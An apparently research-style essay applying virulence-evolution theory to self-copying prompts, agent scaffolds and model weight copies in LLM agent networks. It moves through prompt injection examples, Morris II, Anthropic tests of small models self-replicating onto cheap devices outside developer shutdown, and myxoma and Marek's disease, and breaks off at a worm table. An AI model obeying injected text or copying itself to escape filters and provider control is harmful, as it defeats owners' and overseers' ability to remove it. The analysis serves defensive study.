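# Which self-propagating behaviors selection would favor in networks of LLM agents

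## What copies itself between AI agents, and what selection needs

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given. An LLM agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, such as by searching the web, reading and sending e-mail, running code or changing files. Companies run many agents, often in teams, and these agents pass one another messages, files and tools. Some of what they pass along can cause itself to be copied again. A message may lead the agent that reads it to send the same message to others. An agent program may install itself on a second computer, and a model may copy its own parameters onto new hardware. In each case the *replicator* is the pattern that passes from copy to copy, as distinct from the agent or machine that temporarily carries it.

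Defenders delete replicators when they find them. If copies differ in ways that affect how long they last or how often they copy themselves, repeated deletion will change which kinds are common. Biologists have long reasoned this way about pathogens. Whether the reasoning applies to AI agents depends on details such as what a copy contains, how closely it matches its original, and who can switch it off.

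### How agents work, and why text can steer them

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, describes an agent by four properties: it works with little human oversight, pursues complex goals through planning, acts on the world through tools, and handles loosely specified tasks. For tracking a replicator, an agent's parts matter more than its properties. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) splits an agent into a program that calls tools, a task from the user, and a language model that reads content and chooses actions. Everything around the model (the program, the tools, and any memory that lasts between sessions) is called the *scaffold*.

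*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist manipulation, describes an agent as working in turns. The model starts with the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. At each turn it either calls a tool or writes a final answer. A tool call does something in the outside world and returns a result, such as a web page or an e-mail, which the scaffold adds to the text the model reads before its next turn. So the model's input grows as the job goes on, and part of it comes from strangers.

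Increasingly, it also comes from other agents. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of the standards that connect agents, describes two of the main ones. MCP (Model Context Protocol) links an agent to tools. A2A (Agent-to-Agent), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different organizations find one another, negotiate permissions, exchange messages and hand over tasks without a person in between.

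Agents are vulnerable because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions it should follow and data it should only process. *Prompt injection* is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Databases once had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by making the software treat user input only as data. David C doubts that LLMs will ever have a similar fix, because a model just predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.

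An agent that ignored every instruction in its inputs would be safer but much less useful. In an example from *RAISED*, a website legitimately tells a customer's agent to enter a code from the customer's inbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, adds that tool descriptions, downloadable "skills" and add-ons work by giving the agent new instructions, and that the source of an instruction is hard to establish. Defenses help, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that prompt injection was succeeding less often, though skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. That figure is a year old and may no longer hold for the best models.

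A *self-replicating prompt* is text that leads a model to pass the same text on to other models. In 2024, researchers built Morris II to spread between e-mail assistants through prompt injection. Self-replicating text can also arise without an attacker. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (2024), Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly fed small language models their own output, and the models settled into repeating themselves. In the paper's printed examples, two of the three models ended up endlessly exchanging offers to help.

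### Three carrier types

A replicator can be a prompt, a scaffold or a *weight copy*, meaning a copy of a model's trained parameters that can run on another machine.

| | Prompt | Scaffold | Weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a copy | Text | Program, stored notes, tool settings | The model's parameters |
| What it needs to run | An agent that reads it and acts on it | A computer and access to a model | Enough memory and processing power for the model, plus a scaffold |
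| Usual size | Kilobytes or less | Kilobytes to megabytes | Gigabytes to terabytes |
| Source of variation | Rewording | Edits to code, notes or settings | Retraining or compression |
| Who can delete it | Whoever controls the inbox, document or memory that holds it | The computer's owner; a model company can also cut off access | Whoever controls the hardware |

A prompt cannot copy itself and relies on an agent or a person to do it. For this reason, *Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay that applies the biology of parasites to patterns spreading among chatbots and their users, compares such a pattern to a virus. The essay counts people among the carriers, since someone who posts the text on a forum has copied it just as an agent would. Deleting one copy is easy, but finding the rest is harder because they may be in inboxes, shared documents and the stored memories of agents with many different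 owners.

A scaffold needs a model, usually one that belongs to someone else. The AI Agent Index found that most of the products it surveyed rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. If one of these companies recognizes a copied scaffold's traffic, it can stop the scaffold by closing the account it uses, without finding the computer it runs on. The companies can't do this when a scaffold runs on a freely downloadable model.

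How easily a model's weights can spread depends on the hardware needed to run them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the largest models may exceed 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have a few billion. Researchers at Anthropic took a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (about 52 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter) and ran it, slowly, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No company can shut down a model running on hardware like that. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's own account of the work, point out that such a replicator could carry its weights along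 or download them again from a public hub. If it downloads them, very little has to travel between machines, and whoever runs the hub gains some control over the spread.

The types overlap in practice. A copy of a model's weights does nothing without a scaffold, and scaffolds contain prompts. The useful way to tell the types apart is by what a new host must receive before it can infect the next one.

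### Counting infections

The terms for measuring spread come from epidemiology. A *host* is the agent, machine or person whose resources a replicator uses to make copies. *Removal* is the end of an infection, which happens when the host dies or recovers, or when a defender detects the replicator and shuts it down. *R0* ("R-nought") is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when all the others are still susceptible.

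Suppose an infected agent sends four messages a day that carry a replicator, and one in ten infects its recipient, for an average of 0.4 new infections a day. If defenders take five days on average to clean the agent, R0 is 0.4 × 5 = 2. Starting from 100 infected agents, the next three rounds bring 200, 400 and 800 new infections, and growth continues until susceptible agents run short. If defenders take two days to remove the same replicator, R0 is 0.8. The next three rounds then bring 80, 64 and 51 new infections, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 infections, including the first 100.

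How fast a replicator spreads depends on its *generation time* as well as R0. Generation time is the average time between a host's infection and the infections it causes. If R0 is 2, the number of new infections per round grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds. That takes ten hours if the generation time is an hour, and a month if it is three days. Prompts can travel as fast as agents exchange messages, but Zhou and Freeman expect a small weight-based replicator to need days to double. Generation time also limits how fast a replicator can adapt. *Persona Parasitology* observes that text reaching potential hosts every day gets feedback much sooner than text that spreads by ending up in a later model's training data.

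*Virulence* is the harm a replicator does to its host. In mathematical models, it is the extra rate at which infection removes hosts. For an agent, harm might mean a ruined task or a large bill, and an owner who notices either may shut the agent down, so virulence and detection are harder to separate here than in medicine. The trade-off model, in which faster transmission comes with more harm, does not guarantee that successful replicators become mild, as biologists once thought pathogens did.

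### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals in those differences (heredity), and some variants must leave more copies than others (differential reproduction). All three must hold for the same trait. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with LLM agents built around these conditions.

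One arm of the experiment lacked the third condition. Twenty agents, which differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions each model received), answered arithmetic questions. Every round, the experimenters removed two agents at random, and a model made replacements by rewriting the prompts of randomly chosen agents. Average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. The change was not statistically significant across ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the rewriting model tended to write fuller instructions. A trait can become common because the copying process is biased toward it, and distinguishing that bias from selection requires a comparison group like this one.

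Heredity is the condition for selection that prompts may not meet. The relevant measure is *copying fidelity*, how closely a copy matches its original in the features that affect further spread. Stenzel and colleagues distinguish three levels at which two texts can match: the same tokens in the same order, the same embedding (the list of numbers by which a model represents a text), or just the same meaning. The largest model in their study, Mistral, kept swapping words such as "essential" and "vital" while preserving the meaning. When the two smaller models worked on a shared pool of texts, one always added a space at the start and the other always added a line break at the end. Fidelity was poor by the first standard and good by the third. Which standard matters depends on what makes the text spread. Paraphrasing does no harm if the text spreads because of its meaning, but it stops the spread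 if that depends on an exact string of characters.

Copying accuracy can determine whether a replicator survives. If each infected agent passes a text to two others, but only 40% of the copies keep the part that causes further copying, each host produces an average of 0.8 working copies. The replicator then dies out even though its transmission rate looks high. Stenzel and colleagues' models were small even in 2024, so they are not a reliable guide to today's rates.

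Scaffolds are in a better position, at least in theory. Copying a file normally reproduces it exactly, and an agent that can edit its own code, notes or tool settings can pass on the edited version. The changes need not be random. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, argues that evolving AI systems in general, unlike organisms, could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

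Copying a model's weights reproduces them almost exactly, so heredity is nearly perfect and there is hardly any variation. Retraining a model takes much more computing power than running it, and a cheap television box is poorly suited to the task. Compressing a model to fit smaller hardware does change its parameters, but usually for the worse. Selection could still favor some models over others, such as those that run on more kinds of device, but only among the models that developers have released. Variation is more likely to come from whatever is copied along with the weights. Nolan reports a test in which Anthropic let small models write notes for later copies, so the notes changed between generations while the model stayed the same. The first generation managed to set up a working model 45% of the time, and the best later generation reached 84%.

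Defenders can create the third condition. If a filter catches some wordings and misses others, the ones it misses leave more copies, even if all of them were equally infectious before.

### Spreading, evolving and being designed

Setup became more reliable across generations as the models wrote down advice in those notes and their successors used it. This is closer to learning, though it is easy to mistake for evolution. As Nolan describes the test, different sets of notes never competed with each other.

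A replicator spreads when the number of its copies grows. This requires an R0 above 1, meaning that each copy produces more than one new copy on average, and even a single text that never changes can spread this way. A population evolves by natural selection when its mix of variants shifts because some leave more copies than others. In design, someone alters the replicator on purpose and releases the result. If a malicious programmer releases a second version of a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help) and it spreads further than the first, the improvement may come entirely from the programmer's changes rather than from natural selection.

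Selection and design can also work together. Engineers already use evolutionary algorithms to search for better prompts (Pilgrim and colleagues cite Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt), but a person decides what counts as better. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) calls this kind of human-controlled evolution a *breeder scenario* and contrasts it with an *ecosystem scenario*, in which the environment determines which variants survive. Whether AI systems will move from the first to the second is disputed. The difference between design and selection matters for prediction because a designer can jump straight to a complicated trait, whereas selection can reach it only through intermediate versions that each spread well enough to survive. Selection can also produce an outcome that nobody wanted.

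The agents don't have to intend the spread. *Persona Parasitology* discusses "spiral personas", chatbot characters that spread between users and models, partly through texts that users posted online. The essay treats the persona as a symptom and the underlying pattern of information as the replicator. On this view, a persona could sincerely want peaceful coexistence while the pattern that produces it spreads aggressively and harms its hosts. This is an argument by analogy, but the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues supports the general point. In one of its markets, agents were charged for every token they wrote, and average accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as prompts that discouraged written working took over. No agent knew about the charge, received feedback or had a memory, so none of them can have planned this. The experimenters' software copied the prompts, so the result is evidence about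 intention, not about how well prompts spread by themselves. Conversely, the small models in Anthropic's network test had the task of spreading but failed to string the steps together. An agent's stated aims are therefore weak evidence of how successfully the patterns it carries will spread.

The question to answer is therefore which traits would become more common in a particular type of carrier under a particular kind of removal. Asking only which replicators would win is too loose, because a filter that recognizes certain phrases and an owner who shuts down expensive agents remove different replicators, and neither affects a copy of a model's weights running on a stranger's television box.

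## What the theory of virulence predicts

Biologists have long asked how much harm a pathogen will do to its host after many generations of selection. For much of the twentieth century, the usual answer was that it would do less and less. A pathogen that kills its host has nowhere left to live, so milder strains should outlast deadlier ones. Alizon, Hurford and colleagues (2009) call this the avirulence hypothesis in *Virulence evolution and the trade-off hypothesis*. *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* traces the idea to the pathologist Theobald Smith, although his own theory was more complex than later summaries of it.

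Some old associations between hosts and pathogens fit the hypothesis. Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of Virulence*, points out that the monkey relatives of HIV apparently cause no disease in their natural hosts after millions of years together. But Nowak also gives counterexamples. Malaria is ancient and still kills, and nematode worms seriously harm fig wasps even though wasps preserved in amber were already infected 20 million years ago. Gordon Ball raised this objection as early as 1943 but, according to Alizon and Michalakis (2015) in *Adaptive virulence evolution*, had no theory to replace the old one.

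### Myxoma virus in rabbits

Myxoma virus is the best-documented case of a pathogen becoming milder, and it also shows what is wrong with the avirulence hypothesis. The virus causes a harmless skin tumor in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but a lethal disease, myxomatosis, in European rabbits. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) recounts how Australian researchers infected wild European rabbits at five sites in 1950, hoping to control them as pests. The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out. That December it reappeared, and mosquitoes breeding in floodwater quickly carried it across the southeast.

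The released strain killed up to 99.8% of infected rabbits. Within two years slightly milder strains dominated in the wild, even though people kept releasing the original, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Frank Fenner and his co-workers followed the change by infecting small groups of laboratory rabbits, usually five or six, with viruses collected in the field. The laboratory rabbits had not been through the epidemic, so a change in their death rate meant that the virus had changed. The researchers sorted the viruses into grades:

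| Grade | Rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Under 50% | Not determined |

Grade 1 soon became rare, and grade 3 dominated for the next 30 years. The virus became milder, but the typical strain still killed 70% to 95% of unselected rabbits.

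Transmission explains why the decline stopped there. A mosquito picks up the virus on its mouthparts while probing infected skin, and it passes the infection on efficiently only if the skin holds enough virus. Grade 1 viruses reached that level quickly but then killed the rabbit. Grade 4 viruses stayed above it for a long time. The rabbit's immune system soon controlled grade 5 viruses, so they spread poorly too. Experiments with fleas similarly found that the best sources of infection were rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died.

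Grade 4 spread best in laboratory rabbits, but the more virulent grade 3 was more common in the wild. Kerr and colleagues suggest this was probably because wild rabbits were evolving resistance. At one site, the share of rabbits killed by a standard test strain fell from 90% to 26% over seven yearly epidemics. A virus causes milder disease in resistant rabbits, so it must be more virulent to spread equally well.

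In 1952 a French landowner infected two rabbits on his estate with a different strain. The virus escaped and spread across western Europe, cutting Britain's wild rabbit population by an estimated 99%. The climate and the main insect carriers were different, but milder viruses and resistant rabbits appeared there as well.

The virulence of the myxoma virus in Australia did not stabilize either. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes samples from the 1990s that caused a lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits. Some killed faster than the strain released in 1950. The proposed explanation is that the virus evolved in response to resistance in wild rabbits.

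### The trade-off model

In the early 1980s Roy Anderson and Robert May supplied the theory that Ball had lacked. Let β be the rate at which an infected host infects others when susceptible hosts are plentiful. Let α be virulence, the rate at which infection kills hosts, and let m be the rate of all removal unrelated to virulence, including recovery and death from other causes. An infection then lasts 1/(m + α) on average, and R0 is the rate of new infections multiplied by that time:

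R0 = β / (m + α)

If β is fixed, R0 is highest when α is zero, which is the avirulence hypothesis. Anderson and May let β depend on α. A pathogen that multiplies faster in its host may spread more easily and also do more damage. Selection then favors the level of virulence that best balances the two.

The balance depends on how β rises with α. A common assumption is that it rises steeply at first and then levels off:

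β = bα / (k + α)

Here b is the highest possible transmission rate, and k is the virulence at which transmission reaches half of b. Putting this into the first formula gives R0 = bα / [(k + α)(m + α)]. The easiest way to find its maximum is to turn it upside down and look for the minimum of (k + α)(m + α)/α, which multiplies out to

α + km/α + k + m

Only the first two terms change with α. Their product is always km, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which makes the best virulence α = √(km).

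Suppose that k is 1 and m is 0.25, with all rates per week. The best α is √0.25 = 0.5. If b is 9, a strain with this virulence has an R0 of 4. Strains with half or twice this virulence have an R0 of 3.6, so they lose to it.

If farmers start to cull animals without checking which are infected, and m rises to 1, the best α doubles to 1. Sparing a host that will probably die soon gives the pathogen little extra time to spread, so selection favors faster transmission even if it kills the host sooner. Culling still helps in the short run, since it cuts the R0 of the original strain from 4 to 2. But the more virulent strain has an R0 of 2.25 under the same cull and will replace the original.

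An observer could easily miss the rise in virulence. Before the cull, the disease kills two thirds of infected animals (0.5 out of a total removal rate of 0.75). With the cull, the new strain kills only half, because the cull kills many of them first. Alizon and Michalakis warn that when other causes of death become more common, virulence as the model defines it can rise while the share of infected hosts that the disease kills falls.

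Removal that targets sick animals has the opposite effect. Suppose total removal is m + cα, where c is 1 when deaths from the disease are the only removal proportional to virulence. If c is 4, farmers remove three animals that look ill for every one the disease kills. The same algebra gives a best virulence of √(km/c). With m at 0.25 and c at 4, that is 0.25, half its value when c is 1.

| Removal | m | c | Best α | R0 of the original strain (α = 0.5) | R0 of the best strain |
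|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Indiscriminate culling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Removal by symptoms | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When farmers do both, the two effects on virulence cancel out, and even the best strain can only just replace itself.

The quantity √(km) does not depend on b, so better hygiene or fewer contacts between hosts would lower b and R0 without changing which strain does best once the disease has settled into a population. This counts against the once-popular policy idea that reducing transmission would also select for milder pathogens. Ebert and Bull, in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, found little theoretical justification for that idea and no empirical evidence.

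The intermediate optimum also depends on the curve levelling off. If transmission instead rises in direct proportion to virulence, R0 keeps rising with α, and selection favors maximum virulence. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* gives the same rule for both cases. In the experiment described in *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution*, greater virulence had no apparent disadvantage for parasites that produced more spores. Virulence rose, and host populations died out.

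### Growing outbreaks

Selection favors the strain with the highest R0 only once an epidemic has settled. While an outbreak is growing, early infections contribute more to its spread than late ones because they have more time to multiply. Selection then favors the strain with the highest growth rate, β − (m + α), even if each of its infections produces fewer new ones in total. The lecture notes *evolution of virulence* conclude that the virulence selection favors is therefore higher during growth.

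In the example above, with b at 9 and k at 1, growth is fastest at α = √(bk) − k = 2, which is four times the α of the strain that wins in the long run. Each infection with the faster-growing strain causes only 2.7 others, compared with 4 for the long-run winner. But it causes them sooner, so the strain grows at 3.75 per week instead of 2.25.

*Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues, 2013) tested this with lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Ordinary lambda usually inserts itself into the bacterium's genome and lies dormant, passing to both daughter cells when the bacterium divides. A mutant strain that differs by one point mutation is much more likely to burst the cell and release new viruses. The researchers marked the two strains with different fluorescent colors and mixed equal numbers of bacteria carrying each strain. They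 used this mixture to start continuously fed cultures with either 1% or 100% of the cells infected.

In the cultures that started at 1%, nearly every cell was infected after about ten hours. The virulent mutant's share of the virus population rose for the first seven hours and then began to fall. Bursting a cell helps the virus spread only if there are uninfected cells nearby, and by then there were few. In the cultures that started fully infected, the mutant's share fell from the beginning. A second experiment, with starting levels of 1%, 10% and 99%, confirmed that the mutant's peak was higher when fewer cells were infected at the start.

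The mutant was also always more common among free-floating viruses than among those inside living cells. Someone who sampled only free-floating viruses would have overestimated the whole population's virulence.

The model could predict these cultures so well because they were small and well mixed, with two known strains and hardly any time for new mutations. Berngruber and colleagues expect the same temporary advantage wherever faster transmission has a drawback, but they expect precise predictions to get worse as new mutations appear.

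### Shared hosts and routes of transmission

A cell that carries dormant lambda is immune to infection by a second copy, which also kept the experiment simple. Many pathogens, however, share hosts. A strain that uses its host sparingly may then lose the host to a strain that exploits it more heavily, so the competitor benefits from the host having been kept alive. Alizon and Michalakis explain that this can maintain virulence even if virulent strains spread no faster between hosts. Rival computer worms have also infected the same machine.

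Evolution inside a single host can even work against spread. Mutants that multiply faster take over the host, although they may be no better at reaching the next one. Biologists call this short-sighted evolution. The rule that the strain with the highest R0 wins can also fail when strains share a host. *Death is overrated* (Kennedy, 2023) lists shared hosts among the exceptions, along with spatial structure and differences between hosts.

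Selection on virulence also depends on how a pathogen spreads. A pathogen that passes from parent to offspring spreads only if its host reproduces, so selection should favor strains that do the host less harm. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports this effect. If most new infections happen close to old ones, an aggressive strain soon uses up the hosts around it, and models reviewed in *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* often predict that selection will favor less virulent strains.

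The biologist Paul Ewald argued that pathogens carried by insects should be more virulent than those that spread directly, since insects can still bite a bedridden host. Kennedy notes that definitive data for this hypothesis are still missing. It is a natural idea to apply to software, since an infected machine does not have to move to infect others.

In the simple model, if every strain survives equally well outside the host, survival multiplies R0 by a constant, as b does, and the best virulence stays the same. Copies left behind can go on infecting others after the host dies, but its death still stops the production of new ones. The best virulence changes if survival and virulence are linked. Alizon and Michalakis cite data on human respiratory pathogens that show such a correlation, and data on bacterial viruses suggesting that those that last longer outside their hosts grow more slowly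 inside them. A study of transmission only between living hosts would miss both relationships.

### Spread before symptoms

Hosts can be removed for showing symptoms only once they have them, and by then they may already have infected others. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) measured this problem in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* using θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or from people who never develop any.

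If health workers isolate everyone perfectly as soon as symptoms start, each case still causes R0 × θ new infections, where θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. The outbreak shrinks only if that number is below 1, so θ must be less than 1/R0. If R0 is 4, isolation alone can work only when less than a quarter of transmission happens before symptoms.

Imperfect isolation leaves less room. If isolation prevents a share ε of transmission after symptoms begin, each case causes R0 × (1 − ε + εθ) others. With an R0 of 4 and a θ of 10%, isolation that is 90% effective brings this down to 0.76, and the outbreak dies out. At 75% the figure is 1.3 and the outbreak grows. Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four diseases, from which the limit on θ follows:

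| Disease | R0 | Limit on θ for perfect isolation (1/R0) | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS (2003) | 2–4 | 25–50% | Below 11% |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 10–25% | 0–20% |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | Above about 5% | 30–50% |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | At least about 20% | Above 80% |

SARS was the easiest of the four to control. HIV spreads much less readily than smallpox can, but isolating people with symptoms would have done little against its early spread because nearly all transmission happened before symptoms appeared. For COVID-19, *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* used a central estimate that 48% of transmission happens before symptoms. At that level, isolating people with symptoms is not enough to control the disease if R0 is above about 2.1.

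Delay has the same effect as a longer symptom-free period. If two days pass between first symptoms and isolation, infections caused in those two days count toward θ. Tracing the contacts of known cases can partly offset this, since it finds infected people before they fall ill. In Fraser and colleagues' model, tracing reduced transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective, but it made little difference when θ was very high.

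Fraser and colleagues' result exposes a weakness in the term cα, although they did not model evolution. The term is accurate only if defenders can recognize a virulent infection from its first day. If a host passes on most of its infections before it looks ill, removing it afterwards prevents few new infections, so selection for mildness is weak. A strain could also escape removal by causing symptoms later, without becoming any milder.

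### Vaccines that keep hosts alive

Some vaccines, called "leaky" vaccines, protect hosts from illness without stopping them from infecting others. Sylvain Gandon and colleagues worked out how these vaccines should affect virulence. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains that leaky vaccines make exploiting a host less harmful to the pathogen itself, so selection favors pathogens that grow faster, spread more and do more harm to unvaccinated hosts. A vaccine that blocks transmission doesn't have this effect, because pathogens can't adapt to vaccinated hosts if they can't spread from them.

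The formula for removal by symptoms also applies here, with c below 1 and α defined as the virulence the strain would show in an unvaccinated host. Suppose everyone has a vaccine that prevents three quarters of deaths from the disease but leaves transmission and recovery unchanged. Then c is 0.25, and with k at 1 and m at 0.25, the best α is 1, twice what it was without the vaccine.

*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens that spreads through contaminated dust. The researchers infected groups of 20 chickens with one of five strains. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months. The two deadliest killed all of them within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds mostly survived and shed less virus on any given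 day, but they kept shedding it for weeks. Vaccination therefore increased the total amount of virus that birds shed from the deadliest strain by a factor of several thousand or so, to more than the total from the mildest strain.

In a second experiment, Read and colleagues tested whether this virus spread to other birds by housing ten infected chickens with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. When the infected birds were unvaccinated and carried either of the two deadliest strains, they died too soon to infect any companions, but when they were vaccinated, all of their companions caught the virus and died. A third strain took only six days longer to kill all its unvaccinated hosts, which was long enough for them to shed about 100 times as much virus as birds with the deadliest two strains and infect every companion.

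Vaccinating hens had a similar effect through the antibodies they passed to their chicks. In a final test with commercial chickens, the deadliest strain infected every companion bird, vaccinated or not. Vaccinated companions stayed infectious about two weeks longer than unvaccinated ones.

The experiments show that vaccination can keep a very deadly strain in circulation but, as Read and colleagues stress, not that it created such strains. Marek's disease became more virulent while much else in the poultry industry was changing. For example, the lifespan of chickens raised for meat halved. In the trade-off model, this raises m, which favors virulence with or without a vaccine.

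In a later experiment, reported in *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds, probably because they received a smaller dose. In *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, Bull and Antia (2022) found that the original theory depended heavily on one particular form of trade-off.

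### How good is the evidence for a trade-off?

Bull and Lauring (2014) make the same complaint about the theory as a whole in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*. They point out that many common human viruses spread very well and kill 0.1% to 1% of the people who fall ill, or fewer. If host death were the main limit on transmission, these viruses should have room to become more transmissible and somewhat deadlier. They haven't, which suggests that something else limits transmission, perhaps the immune system or a physical limit on how fast a virus can enter cells and multiply.

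In the standard model, a new strain spreads if it raises transmission by a larger percentage than it lowers host survival. Kennedy gives the example of a cold virus that kills almost nobody and infects one new person a day for five days. A mutant that infected 1.01 people a day could kill nearly 1% of its hosts and still spread as well as the original. That would make it about as deadly as the virus that causes COVID-19, but no cold virus is known to have evolved this way.

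Bull and Lauring also object that biologists have rarely measured the curve the theory depends on. Comparing strains that differ in both virulence and transmission takes careful work, and a correlation between the two doesn't show whether the curve levels off. Even the myxoma case is more complicated than textbooks suggest. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that researchers first described it as a trade-off between virulence and recovery, in which more virulent strains had an advantage because surviving rabbits took longer to clear them.

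Alizon and Michalakis accept much of this but think the tests have measured the wrong thing. A virulent strain might benefit from surviving longer outside the host, or suffer because its host has fewer contacts, and a test of virulence against transmission would then show no relationship. They propose comparing virulence with the number of new infections a strain causes over its whole life cycle. In a study of a parasite of monarch butterflies, for example, researchers multiplied the chances that an infected caterpillar becomes an adult, that the adult mates, and that its eggs and offspring pick up the parasite. Strains with intermediate numbers of spores did best.

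The other strong cases in their review are myxoma, HIV and cauliflower mosaic virus, which is a short list for such an influential theory. Alizon and Michalakis also concede that the theory's supporters could always explain away a failed test by pointing to an unmeasured trade-off. Their method avoids this only when researchers can follow the entire life cycle, which is often impossible. A broader review, *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015), found some notable successes but a poor connection overall between theory and data.

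Kennedy's own answer is that detection often reduces a pathogen's transmission more than killing its host does, because people who feel ill stay at home and others avoid them. If D is the share of infections that are detected and f is the resulting drop in transmission from those hosts, R0 falls by the fraction fD. Suppose a new strain of the cold virus keeps people at home for one of their five infectious days. It loses a fifth of its transmission and must be 25% more infectious the rest of the time to make up for this. That loss is far larger than the one caused by the 1% risk of death in the earlier example.

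The few available measurements suggest that detection greatly reduces a pathogen's fitness. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, people with flu-like illness had 75% fewer contacts per day. When researchers injected wild house mice with a substance that made them feel sick, 40% dropped out of their social groups entirely. Across the human and animal cases that Kennedy collected, detection typically reduced a pathogen's fitness as much as killing 20% to 80% of its hosts would have. But the evidence is limited, and Kennedy thinks experiments to test whether detection shapes virulence may be too difficult to run in a laboratory.

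### Which assumptions carry over to software

The accounting used for rabbits applies fairly easily to e-mail agents. Scheduled restarts, expired sessions and retired machines contribute to m. An owner who shuts down an agent because it is wasting money contributes to c. The distinction between growing and settled outbreaks also holds, and the growing phase could last long if companies keep adding agents faster than a replicator infects them.

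The link between harm and spread is much less secure. A virus has to use its host's cells to multiply, so copying does some damage. The closest parallel is a weight copy, which needs memory, processing power and bandwidth that the owner may miss. A prompt may need only one extra message. If it can spread without disturbing the agent's work, any harm it does can only hinder its spread, and the old avirulence hypothesis becomes a reasonable guide after all. If it spreads by making an agent flood its contacts with messages, harm and transmission rise together and the trade-off model applies. Either way, researchers would have to measure b and k, which biologists have managed for only a handful of pathogens.

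The model also assumes that strains pass on their level of virulence. Myxoma viruses mostly kept the same grade of virulence, at least over a few infections. A prompt that each agent paraphrases may not keep its level of virulence long enough for selection to act on it. A replicator that a programmer redesigns need not stay on the curve.

LLM agents also differ from rabbits as hosts. At the site researchers followed, Australian rabbits took seven generations to become resistant, whereas a software company can send a fix to every customer in a day. But unlike a dead rabbit, an infected agent can be restored by its owner from a backup within minutes. If the backup has the same weakness, the agent is susceptible again, so the replicator loses less when a host is removed than it does in the model.

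In Gandon and colleagues' model, defenders remove hosts one at a time, and a strain's losses depend on how long each infection lasts. An LLM provider that closes a scaffold's account can stop many copies at once, however mild or virulent they are. A variant survives this by differing from the one the provider recognized. Gandon and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of escape, so their formula for the best virulence doesn't account for it.

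The term cα also equates harm with visibility. The two often go together in a sick animal, but a filter that searches for a known phrase is no more likely to catch a more harmful variant.

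## What the record of computer worms shows

People have released self-copying software since the 1980s, and defenders have patched, filtered and cleaned up after it for just as long. The worms varied widely in speed and harmfulness. Some vanished within days, and others lasted more than a decade. If harm shortens a replicator's life in software, as it can for a virus in rabbits, the more harmful worms should have tended to disappear sooner.

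Much of the evidence comes from large blocks of internet addresses that nobody uses. A worm that tries addresses at random sometimes hits one of these blocks, so researchers who watch the block can count the machines trying to spread the worm. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002), *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) and *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) all used this method. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of Conficker, drew on six years of logs from servers that defenders had set up to intercept the worm's requests for instructions.

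| Worm | Speed | Size | Harm | What became of it |
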